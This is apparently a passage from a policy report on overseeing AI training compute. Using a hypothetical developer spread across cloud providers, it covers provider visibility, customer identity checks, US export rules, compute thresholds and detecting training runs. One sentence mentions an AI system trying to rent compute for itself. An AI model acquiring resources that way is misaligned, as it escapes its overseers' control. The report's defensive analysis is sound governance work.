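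Chip-level activity data is more detailed, and includes how busy each chip's processing units are and how quickly data moves in and out of its memory. Standard tools can collect it, but only some providers did so when Heim and colleagues conducted their interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. It is also more sensitive, because the patterns may reveal details of the customer's data.

Providers that rent out servers don't routinely collect their customers' code, training data, weights or users' prompts, and they generally design their systems so that they can't inspect this material. They may still store it. CoreWeave, for instance, recommends its storage volumes for training code and datasets, but storing the files doesn't give its staff permission to read them, or the keys if the customer has encrypted them.

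So an overseer who asks Provider A for "the logs" of Larch's run will probably get the bill, the network and power data, and perhaps some records of chip activity. The overseer has to ask Larch what it trained the model on.

### How the contract changes the view

The four layers apply to a provider that rents out servers and runs them itself. Larch could instead take a whole-site lease, which gives one developer all the capacity of a data centre, or sell its model through a managed model service such as Amazon Bedrock. The table shows what each party can normally see, inferred from the machines and software it controls. Contracts can let a party see more or less than this.

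| Contract | Provider | Developer | End customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-site lease | Power, cooling, physical access and perhaps total network traffic; chip activity only if it also runs the machines | Everything on the machines it runs: chip activity, code, data, weights and prompts | Its own prompts, outputs and bill; usually not which site answered |
| Rented servers | Hardware, hours, network traffic and power; sometimes chip activity; normally not code, data or prompts | Its own code, data, weights and prompts; not other customers' work or the provider's wider network | Its own prompts, outputs and bill; usually not which provider's machines answered |
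| Managed model service | The customer's account, number of requests and hardware use; its software also handles prompts and outputs, though the terms may bar staff from reading or keeping them | Usually total sales and usage; often not the customers' names or prompts | Its own prompts, outputs and bill; the model's name and often the region; not the weights or the particular machines |

Under a whole-site lease, the building's owner may know very little. If Larch brings its own chips, the landlord can tell that the site is drawing 200 megawatts but not whether Larch is training a model or serving one. Epoch AI lists the developer QTS as the builder of the Fairwater site in Atlanta, Microsoft as the tenant and owner of the chips, and OpenAI as a likely user. QTS could probably supply power records, but an overseer would have to ask Microsoft about chip activity, and only OpenAI could explain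 the purpose of its jobs.

Larch knows much less about how people use its model through Provider C's managed service than through its own app, although the weights are identical. When Larch runs its app on rented servers, it receives every prompt, and the provider normally reads none. When a bank uses the model through the managed service, Provider C knows that the customer is a bank and its software processes the prompts, while Larch may see only that its own sales have risen.

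Some arrangements fall between the two. Fireworks AI supplied both the chips and the software that ran Cursor's model, so its software handled every rollout, but the rollouts came from Cursor's own training run rather than from outside customers. An overseer would need to ask who operates the software at each stage, because contracts with the same name can give a provider very different access.

### How encryption in use narrows the view

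Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent over a network, but a processor has to decrypt the file to work on it. At that point, someone with enough control over the machine could copy the contents. Confidential computing removes most of this risk by having the hardware decrypt code and data only inside a protected area that the provider's staff and operating software can't access.

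Larch's software would first ask Provider B's machine for an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of what software the machine has loaded. If that software is what Larch expects, Larch sends the key that decrypts the weights. Provider B can then run the model without being able to read its weights, which reduces the risk of placing an unreleased model on another company's machines. Larch still has to trust the chip's maker and the maker's security.

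The drawback for an overseer is that Provider B loses whatever access it had to the bottom layer. Provider B still knows how many chips Larch rented, for how long, how much power they drew and how much data went in and out. Some chip-level measurements may also disappear, because a detailed trace of the hardware's activity could reveal what the encryption is supposed to hide. The loss is small for rented servers, since the provider wasn't reading code or prompts anyway. It is larger for a managed service, because if the service encrypts prompts so that even its own staff can't read them, the staff can't review suspicious conversations.

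Confidential computing could also give overseers evidence that they can't get now. Heim and colleagues suggested that customers might use it to prove facts about their work to a provider or regulator without handing over their code and data. For example, Larch could register a digital fingerprint of the model it had reported to the government. Provider B's machines could then attest that they had loaded a file with the same fingerprint, and an official could confirm that the model in service was the reported one without seeing its weights.

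In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that checks this detailed would need further technical development. Someone would also have to examine the software behind each approved fingerprint, because an attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. Each attestation covers only the machine that issues it, so Larch could provide an attestation from Provider B while running a different version of the model at Provider C.

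## Checking who the customer is

The company Provider A bills may not be the one using the chips. Banks have long had to find out who is behind an account, and *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how compute providers could do the same. The paper is addressed to the US government and covers only customers who develop models, leaving inference for later work.

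### The check in order

Egan and Heim wanted full checks only for customers near a compute threshold. They suggested initially setting it around the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and Larch wants to rent enough chips from Provider A to cross it.

Provider A first checks Larch's identity. Larch supplies its name, legal form, proof of incorporation, registered address, founding documents and a unique identifier such as a tax number. It also lists its directors, board members and senior managers. Provider A compares these details with domestic and foreign government registries. Egan and Heim add in a footnote that providers should make sure the customer is a real legal entity, in case an AI system tries to rent compute for itself.

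Provider A then identifies the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who holds at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, or who exercises substantial control over it. The control test matters because a company with five equal shareholders, each holding 20%, would have no beneficial owner by shareholding alone. For each owner and each key member of staff, Provider A records a full name and any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document.

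Larch then explains in general terms what it wants the compute for. If it plans to sublet any, Provider A also looks into the companies that will use it. Egan and Heim admit that a stated purpose is hard to verify. They suggest comparing it with the order, since the type of cluster, how the chips connect and the number of hours tend to differ between training and serving.

Once it has the names, Provider A screens them against restricted lists, mainly the US sanctions list and the Entity List, which covers organisations that need a licence to receive certain US goods. Egan and Heim also propose less conclusive warning signs, such as unexplained funding, large data flows to a country of concern, managers affiliated with research institutions there, or a request for far more compute than leading models need. Provider A would report a customer who fits a high-risk profile to the government.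 Some of these signs would also fit an honest company with international staff, so a report is only a reason to investigate further.

The last step repeats for as long as Larch is a customer. Provider A converts the chip-hours it bills (one chip rented for one hour) into a running total of FLOP. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at set points, such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. If a customer reaches the threshold before completing the check, the provider cuts off access.

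At 34% of its top speed, an H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes about 82 million chip-hours. Provider A would get its first warning at 41 million chip-hours and its second at about 65 million. But Provider A can't tell from the bill how efficiently Larch uses the chips. If it cautiously assumed that they always ran at full speed, it would count Larch as crossing the threshold after 28 million chip-hours.

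Egan and Heim expected that providers would rarely be unsure whether a customer would cross the threshold, because developers who need this much compute negotiate with a sales team in advance and most other customers use far less. The largest deals of 2026 fit that expectation. Anthropic's first contract with SpaceX, for more than 220,000 chips, would pass 82 million chip-hours in about 16 days even if every chip were only as fast as an H100. A provider would notice a customer of that size without keeping a running count, and would already know who it was. The count matters more for a smaller developer whose total is near the threshold but whose contracts with separate providers each fall well below it.

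### The law in December 2026

The US has twice moved towards requiring general KYC checks for cloud customers, but it still doesn't require them. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign account holders, mainly to hinder hackers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 extended the plan to AI. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders. It would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners. The US companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

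Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order a year later. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce kept a legal basis for identity checks. It appears to have neither finalised the proposal nor formally withdrawn it. Cloud companies must still obey sanctions law, but they seem to have no general duty to find out who owns their customers.

Export law has moved further. For years it controlled where a company could send chips but not who could use them remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The Bureau concluded that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014. This let Chinese developers train on rented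 chips in South-East Asia.

Congress has tried to close the gap by statute. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled technology over a network. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Senators McCormick and Wyden had introduced a companion bill in December 2025. The Senate does not appear to have voted on either. A separate bill from June 2026, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors said companies needed "legal clarity" before they could report.

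The Commerce Department acted first, with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of compute to a company headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is in one of those places. Commerce will judge applications case by case, and the rule exempts recommendation systems like those of online shops and social media. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced.

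Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the first part of the rule as a restriction on data centres in embargoed countries. The published text is broader and covers data centres "wherever located", so whether the rule applies depends on who the customer's parent company is. But the licence requirement applies to exports and to later transfers abroad, so a data centre in the United States that buys its chips there appears to fall outside it.

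Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or only 2% of the chips Larch would need for a 90-day run at 10^26 FLOP.

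To comply, exporters and data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. This is the closest US cloud law comes to compulsory KYC, though its main purpose is to establish whether a customer belongs to a company from a listed country. An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), also requires "due diligence", but from the factories that make and package chips. A data centre that already served such companies has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Commerce is taking comments until January 19 and may still change the details.

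### What splitting does to the check

When Larch buys from three providers, it goes through the check three times. This is tedious for Larch and doesn't make the result three times as reliable, because each provider reads the same documents and may judge them differently. Amazon has a large compliance department, while a very new provider such as Volta has had little time to build one and has a strong reason to approve its first big customers.

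Each provider also judges only its own contract. Larch could truthfully tell Provider B that it wants chips to answer users' requests, and Provider B would have no reason to ask about the training run at Provider A. The November rule has a similar problem. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole. Under that wording, a Chinese-owned group could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected companies and stay below the limit at every one, unless Commerce reads "linked" broadly.

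A customer that fails one provider's check can try another provider. Egan and Heim asked providers to keep records of the customers they turn down, but those records don't help other providers unless someone shares them. Their account of the history of bank checks suggests that providers won't solve this problem voluntarily. US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty and reporting rose sharply.

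Resellers and subsidiaries are the biggest problem, because a provider can check its customer thoroughly and still not learn who uses the chips. One possible case is Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, which US officials are examining. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports a suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to US chips. Nobody has proved either allegation. If the second is true, Nvidia's direct customer was a Singapore company, and only Megaspeed's customer list would have shown who was using the chips.

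Shell companies make ownership even harder to trace. Egan and Heim hoped that a Treasury rule due to start in January 2024, which required companies to report their beneficial owners, would help. In March 2025, Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider now depends more on what the customer chooses to disclose.

### One group and three providers

Suppose Larch is now a group. The parent, Larch Holdings, rents chips from Provider A to train a model. Its wholly owned Irish subsidiary, Larch Research, rents from Provider B to serve the public. When both providers run short of chips, Larch Research turns to Copse, an independent British reseller that rents from Provider C. Larch has no wish to hide anything. The three providers nevertheless hold these files:

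| | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Larch Holdings | Larch Research | Copse |
| Identifier | US tax number | Irish tax number | British company number |
| Beneficial owners | Larch's founder, with 30% | The same founder, through Larch Holdings | Copse's two owners |
| Stated purpose | Training a language model | Answering users' requests | Reselling compute |
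| Chip-hours | 36 million | 30 million | 34 million |
| Share of the 10^26 FLOP threshold | 44% | 37% | 41% |

Every file is accurate, and no customer has reached the 50% warning. An official who searched all three files for a shared tax number would find no match. A search for a shared beneficial owner would connect the first two files and bring the group's total to 66 million chip-hours, just enough to set off the 80% warning.

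Provider C's file wouldn't come up in either search, because it doesn't mention Larch. The official would need Copse's own records, which show that Larch Research used 20 million of Copse's 34 million chip-hours and other customers used the rest. Larch's total is therefore 86 million chip-hours, or 105% of the threshold. Adding up the three files would have given 100 million, which wrongly includes the 14 million used by Copse's other customers.

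Even the correct total doesn't show that Larch trained a model with 10^26 FLOP. Larch Research told Provider B that it was serving users, and it may have used Copse's chips for that too. Egan and Heim also note that development usually involves trial runs, so a developer's total use may be two to four times the compute in its final training run. By joining the files, the official learns that one group bought enough compute for a large run, but still has to ask Larch how it used that compute.

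### Would a shared identifier help?

Every provider could record the same identifier for the same customer, but that identifier would have to connect each company to its group. Egan and Heim include a unique identifier in their list, but their example, a tax number, belongs to a single legal entity, so it would not show that Larch Holdings and Larch Research are related. The Legal Entity Identifier, already used in finance, is close to what is needed. It is a 20-character code with public records that can also name a company's parent, although companies may decline to name one in some circumstances.

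With a group-level identifier, Providers A and B could recognise Larch without comparing passports and home addresses. They could also reuse part of each other's checks, though they might then repeat each other's mistakes. If Provider A refused Larch and someone circulated the refusal, Provider B could find it under the same identifier.

Copse would still be a problem, because Provider C would correctly record Copse's identifier and never see Larch's. The scheme works only if resellers, including any that rent from Copse, must collect an identifier from each customer and report chip-hours against it. Egan and Heim's request for details of sublessors would partly meet this need. A dishonest customer could also form a new company with a new identifier and a friend listed as its owner. The identifier is much more useful for linking the companies in an honest group like Larch than for exposing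 a front company, so someone would still have to investigate ownership. Egan and Heim thought a government team could do spot checks, because so few customers buy compute on this scale.

Someone also has to compare the providers' customer lists, but competing companies that tell each other who their customers are and how much they buy may break US antitrust law. Egan and Heim cite a 2014 official statement that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they recommend similar guidance for compute. The precedent only partly fits, because a list of Larch's purchases is worth far more to a rival than a warning about a computer virus.

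They also suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. The entries must match exactly, as they would if both companies used the same identifier for each customer. Providers A and B could then discover that they both serve Larch, but they would need a further step to add up its chip-hours. A central register would be simpler, but whoever ran it would hold a very sensitive list.

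### Developers and end users

When Provider A checks Larch, it learns who is building a model but nothing about who will use it. If a bank buys the model through Provider C's managed service, the bank's clients may use it without an account with either Provider C or Larch. Someone Larch has banned from its app might also buy the same model from Provider C.

These users need a different kind of check. A provider can reasonably ask who directs and owns each of a few dozen companies that rent thousands of chips apiece. Larch can't do that for millions of people who want help with an email, and most of them don't pose enough risk to justify it. A sensible scheme might require little from ordinary users and more from those who buy in bulk or want capabilities that could do serious harm. Providers would also be looking for undeclared or reckless training runs when they check developers, but for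 harmful requests when they check users.

The November rule probably doesn't apply to most end users. According to Wiley's alert, the Bureau has historically not treated a foreigner's use of software on a US server as an export if the foreigner can't download the software. Someone who sends questions to Larch's model is in much the same position. The new rule narrows that exception for significant volumes of computing power, so a company that pays for hundreds of chips dedicated to its own use of the model might come closer to the limit, even if it never trains anything.

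### Privacy, cost and foreign trust

Cloud companies offer privacy as part of their service, and customers may fear that identity checks will lead to providers having to monitor their work. Egan and Heim reply that a provider needs only identity documents and the billing records it already keeps, so it never has to open a customer's code or data. This is a good answer when one provider checks one customer, but a weaker one when providers share information, because how much compute a customer buys, and from whom, can be a trade secret. Each provider a customer uses would also keep its own copy of people's home addresses and identity numbers.

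Critics of bank checks complain about the expense, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim expected compute checks to cost far less, because a high threshold would catch only a handful of models, mostly at large providers, and the customers would already have given the same documents to their banks. Their argument depends on the threshold staying high. The November rule's threshold is about 760 H100s, so many more contracts reach it, and a provider has to look into a customer's ownership before it can know that the rule doesn't apply.

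Foreign customers might also avoid US providers that collect information for the US government. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acts alone, it could push customers towards countries with looser rules. They recommend common standards modelled on those of the Financial Action Task Force, the body that coordinates rules against money laundering. They also opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to US clouds, partly because a provider can cut off access to rented chips at any time, while exported chips can't be taken back.

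The November rule deals with part of this problem with less diplomacy. It applies to US chips in foreign data centres, so a customer can't escape it by moving from an American provider to a Malaysian one with the same hardware. The customer can still move to a provider that uses Chinese chips, and American overseers would then have no record of the customer. How many customers do this will depend largely on how good those chips become.

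## Telling training from inference and totalling compute across providers

Once the official has linked Larch's accounts, they must work out how much of the compute went into training each model. Laws set compute thresholds per model, but Providers A, B and C keep their records by customer and job. The official therefore has to find out what kind of work each large job did and how much compute it used, then decide which jobs count toward a model's total.

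### What the thresholds count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model above a threshold of 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. As Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies it to foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. Developers above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law covers developers as soon as they start a training run they intend to take past the threshold, so an official may have to estimate the run's total compute long before it ends.

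New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier model the same way California's law does. An earlier version also covered models made by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The amendment removed that provision, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

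California's law counts the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Its definition doesn't mention synthetic data (training examples written by a model).

Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to a model's capabilities. This includes compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data that isn't public. If Larch's model writes 100 examples and Larch trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out compute for some other work, such as safety tests and failed experiments whose results they discard.

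The table compares the legal totals with what the chips would appear to be doing.

| Work | Looks like | EU total | California total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Training | Counts | Counts |
| Updating weights in reinforcement learning | Training | Counts | Counts |
| Generating rollouts | Inference | Counts, including discarded ones | Probably counts, as part of reinforcement learning |
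| Generating private synthetic data | Inference | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score outputs | Training | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests | Inference | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | Inference | Does not count | Does not count |

The EU entry for rollouts is an interpretation, because the Commission's list doesn't name them. But a rollout is private text that a model writes and a developer uses for training, so it fits both the general rule and the rule on synthetic data.

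The EU total can also include compute that Larch never bought. If Larch starts from another company's weights, or merges several models into one, the Commission expects it to include the compute that produced those weights. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, it has to document only its changes and the new training data. To apply the one-third test, an official needs a figure from the original developer, whose records may be with different compute providers.

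### Why rollouts matter to the total

Suppose Larch uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP with Provider A to pre-train its model. For reinforcement learning, it uses 1 × 10^25 more with Provider A to update the weights and 4 × 10^25 with Provider B to generate rollouts, the same four-to-one ratio as in INTELLECT-2. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. If the official mistook Provider B's machines for an ordinary inference service, they would count 8 × 10^25 and the model would appear to be exempt.

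Provider B could correctly call the work inference, since Larch's model reads a task and writes an answer, as it would for a user. The work is also part of training, because Larch later uses the answer to train a model on Provider A's machines.

Larch might not decide until later whether to train on a job's outputs. It could answer millions of users' questions in spring and train a new model on some of the answers in autumn, so no provider could have labelled the job correctly while it was running. Read literally, the rule on private synthetic data might cover the compute that produced those answers, but the Commission's guidance on estimating compute doesn't discuss the case.

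### Adding up three providers

The Commission estimates training compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips the developer used by each chip's top speed in operations per second, the share of that speed the chips achieved (utilisation), and the number of seconds they ran.

Suppose no provider can rent Larch enough chips for a whole run, so Larch trains its model for 30 days with Provider A, moves the unfinished model to Provider B for another 30 days, and finishes with 30 days at Provider C. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that. Thirty days is 2.592 million seconds, so Provider A's share is:

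40,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP

| Provider | Chips | Compute in 30 days | Share of California's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 41% |
| B | 35,000 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 36% |
| C | 30,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 31% |
| Total | – | 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP | 109% |

No provider sees a job above 10^26 FLOP, although the total for Larch's model is higher. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP doesn't have this problem, because each provider's share is more than three times that amount. Splitting a run matters most when the whole run is only slightly above a threshold.

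The total is also sensitive to utilisation, which a provider can't determine from its bill. If Larch's chips achieved 36% of their top speed instead of 40%, the total would be about 9.8 × 10^25 and the model would fall below California's threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. With that margin around the 40% estimate, the true figure could be anywhere from 7.6 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. California's definition doesn't specify an estimation method or a margin of error.

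Numerical precision is another source of error. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts both kinds equally. If a provider assumed the wrong precision, its compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could use measurements instead of assuming a utilisation rate. The chips' counts of completed instructions would help, as would measurements of the data flowing to and from their memory. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Even a measured figure is only an upper limit for any one model, since Larch may have used some of the compute for something else.

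Larch can make a separate estimate from the model itself. For some large models, training compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. If Larch's model has one trillion weights and trained on 18 trillion tokens, that gives 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, very close to the total from the chips. The two figures come from different evidence, so the official can check one against the other. If the providers' records implied three times as much compute as the formula, Larch would have to explain the difference, which might have an innocent cause such as trial runs.

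### Recognising training from outside

Training leaves physical traces. The software runs the model forward to get a prediction, then works backward through the network to calculate how each weight should change. Inference has no backward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much computation per token as reading text.

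In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large training job to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of chips, keep them steadily busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between them, and exchange little data with the outside world. They proposed that providers identify which of their clusters could train a leading model, collect examples of different jobs on those clusters, and use the examples to build a classifier. When a customer rented such a cluster, the provider would ask what it was for, compare the answer with the classifier's label for the job, and investigate if the two differed.

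Much of the early evidence on telling training from inference came from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a public collection of more than 3,000 computing jobs. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers reached 95% accuracy on it, but those classifiers were sorting AI jobs among ten kinds of model, not separating training from inference. Ansari describes the same figure as accuracy "in identifying AI training", which overstates its relevance. Heim and colleagues also warn that researchers had run most of the jobs, on only a few kinds of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a provider had to report customers to a regulator.

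Better evidence now comes from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), which tested whether a classifier could tell training from all other workloads in 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models. The classifier used nine readings that the chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It needed no access to code, data or weights. It labelled 98.2% of samples correctly and mislabelled 3.1% of non-training samples as training. On chip models it had not been trained on, it was at least 99.4% accurate for ordinary jobs.

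A 3.1% false alarm rate could still be a problem, because a provider may have far more inference jobs than training jobs. If Provider B had 1,000 inference jobs and 10 training jobs and checked each once, it would flag about 41 jobs, 31 of them inference. Checking each job for longer should help, although an inference job that looks like training once may well look like it again. The provider can also make the classifier stricter about what it flags, but it would then miss some training.

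Rahman and Tajdari also tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on them. It always detected disguises it had been trained on. It detected between 43% and 87% of the hardest new ones, which were designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked. Ansari had written two months earlier that nobody had systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion.

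All of these readings come from software on the machine. When Larch rents servers that Provider A runs, Provider A controls that software and can trust it. Under a whole-site lease, Larch may run the machines and could report false readings unless the chips prevented it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on this software by clamping a sensor around the cables that powered a chip. They could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy from five seconds of power draw. Their classifier detected at least 99% of training under three of four new disguises and 48–88% under the fourth, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule for it. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, which would be very expensive in a run that uses tens of thousands of chips.

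But Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, with models of 4 to 21 billion weights, and Rahman and Tajdari's largest machines had eight chips. Larch's model has a trillion weights and trains on tens of thousands of chips. A larger job may be easier to recognise because it produces more traffic between chips, but neither experiment shows this at that scale. Jobs may also be harder to recognise on shared machines. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that software that divides a chip among customers obscures the readings a provider needs to tell who used what. This should matter less for a customer that rents whole machines, as Larch would.

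The more serious gap is that Rahman and Tajdari have no category for reinforcement-learning rollouts. Their classifier would probably label rollouts as inference, because generating them involves no backward pass. More recently, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studied customers who say they are serving users, using recordings with training hidden inside the declared service. That is closer to what an official needs, but rollouts differ from this case too, because nothing is hidden among the outputs and the training happens elsewhere.

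A provider might still recognise rollouts by their network traffic. A public service needs new weights only when Larch releases a new version, while the machines that generate rollouts may receive an update of several gigabytes at every training step. Regular downloads of that size would be unusual for a service that otherwise handles short text requests. This clue is plausible but would need to be tested on real services.

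### Whether splitting makes classification less accurate

Ansari writes that classification accuracy "degrades when training is distributed across providers". Ansari cites only *Distributed and Decentralised Training* for this, and its main text contains no accuracy measurements. The paper argues that a run spread over several cloud companies at once would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information, and says that a developer could probably mask the traffic between sites.

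Those are reasonable arguments about whether anyone would notice that several jobs belong together, but they don't show that Provider B would be worse at recognising its own share as training. In our example, Provider B would still have 35,000 chips doing backward passes for a month.

The closest measurement is Rahman and Tajdari's test of disguises that spread training over several chips in one machine. Their classifier still caught at least 99.6% of the training, which gives some reason for optimism. However, chips in one machine exchange data constantly, and that traffic helped the classifier. A classifier that relied on such traffic might do worse on a run split across companies if the sites exchanged data less often, but until someone tests this, the claim that splitting reduces accuracy is a guess.

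### A detector for split training runs

Even if each provider can recognise its own share of Larch's run, someone still has to combine the shares. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to do this. It covers runs that a developer divides into consecutive or simultaneous jobs, and training disguised as something else.

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can run a leading training job. They also assume that these providers check who their customers are, can record the basic facts about each job without reading the customer's code or data, and report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body. Finally, they assume that developers want a new model within a reasonable time, which they put at no more than about 18 months. They would consider it safe enough if a developer could avoid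 detection only by taking three years or more, since other developers would have moved ahead by then.

Their method starts with a check on each job:

1. The provider identifies the customer and asks what the job is for. If the customer says it is training, the provider labels it "training" and the check ends.
2. Otherwise, the provider works out the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed of the links between machines.
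3. It compares each figure with a limit. Where the legal threshold is 10^26, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 for the total, because several smaller jobs may be parts of one run.
4. If all three figures reach their limits, the label is "training". If only one or two do, it is "potentially training". If none does, it is "non-training".

The next check covers everything the customer runs:

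1. Someone with access to the providers' reports gathers the customer's suspect jobs and looks at every period between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest.
2. For jobs that ran one after another, they add up the operations. They mark the customer for inspection if the sum reaches the legal threshold or if the combined rate reaches the limit.
3. For jobs that ran at the same time, they do the same, but only if the jobs exchanged more than a set amount of data.
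4. They repeat the calculation for combinations of consecutive and simultaneous jobs.

(Read literally, the customer check gathers only jobs labelled "potentially training". It presumably should include those labelled "training" too.)

In the worked example, Larch declares that it is training, so each provider labels its job "training". The customer check adds up the compute from the three consecutive jobs, gets 1.09 × 10^26 FLOP, and marks Larch for inspection. If Larch had described the jobs as something else, their size would still have made them suspect. Seferis and Fist point out that a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't reduce the computation that training needs.

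The job check is designed to risk false alarms rather than miss training runs, so it uses three simple limits instead of a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's, and a job is suspect if it reaches any one of them.

### How the assumptions hold up

| Assumption | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten capable providers | Probably no longer true |
| Providers can record basic facts about jobs | Mostly true for rented servers, less so if the developer runs the machines |
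| Providers check their customers | Uneven, and US law has no general requirement |
| Providers share reports of large jobs | No general scheme exists |
| Developers want a model within about 18 months | Still reasonable |

In 2024, Heim and colleagues named nine especially large cloud and data-centre companies: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Apple, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Some of these mainly serve their own needs. Since then, CoreWeave, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and Volta have all signed contracts worth $10 billion or more with leading developers. Leaving out Apple and Meta and adding these five gives twelve companies. This count is rough, and much of the newer capacity isn't running yet. A better measure would be the number of chips each company has switched on and can connect for a single job.

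Seferis and Fist say the exact number of providers isn't important, which is true for the arithmetic, since adding twelve reports is no harder than adding nine. The number matters more for cooperation, because a single provider that doesn't report can hide part of a run. If providers exchanged reports directly, nine would need 36 pairwise arrangements and twelve would need 66. If they reported to a central body, each would need only one arrangement.

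The assumptions about identity and reporting are weaker. The customer check starts from a customer's identity, so subsidiaries and resellers such as Copse would make it unreliable too. Seferis and Fist seem right that reporting is technically easy and politically difficult, but they overstate what US law requires when they say that providers must already verify their customers' identities.

### What the rate limit would flag

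A limit on operations per second is useful because a developer that moves a run from one provider to another computes at a similar rate throughout. Heim and colleagues had already recommended measuring the rate for this reason. Seferis and Fist would set the limit low enough that training a leading model below it would take at least three or four years.

Spreading 10^26 operations over three years gives a rate limit of about 1.06 × 10^18 operations a second. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second achieves 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilisation, so a customer would reach the limit with about 2,640 such chips. Each of Larch's three jobs in the worked example runs at more than ten times the limit. Under the rate limit, Larch would therefore be due for inspection at every provider, even if nobody added up its total compute across them.

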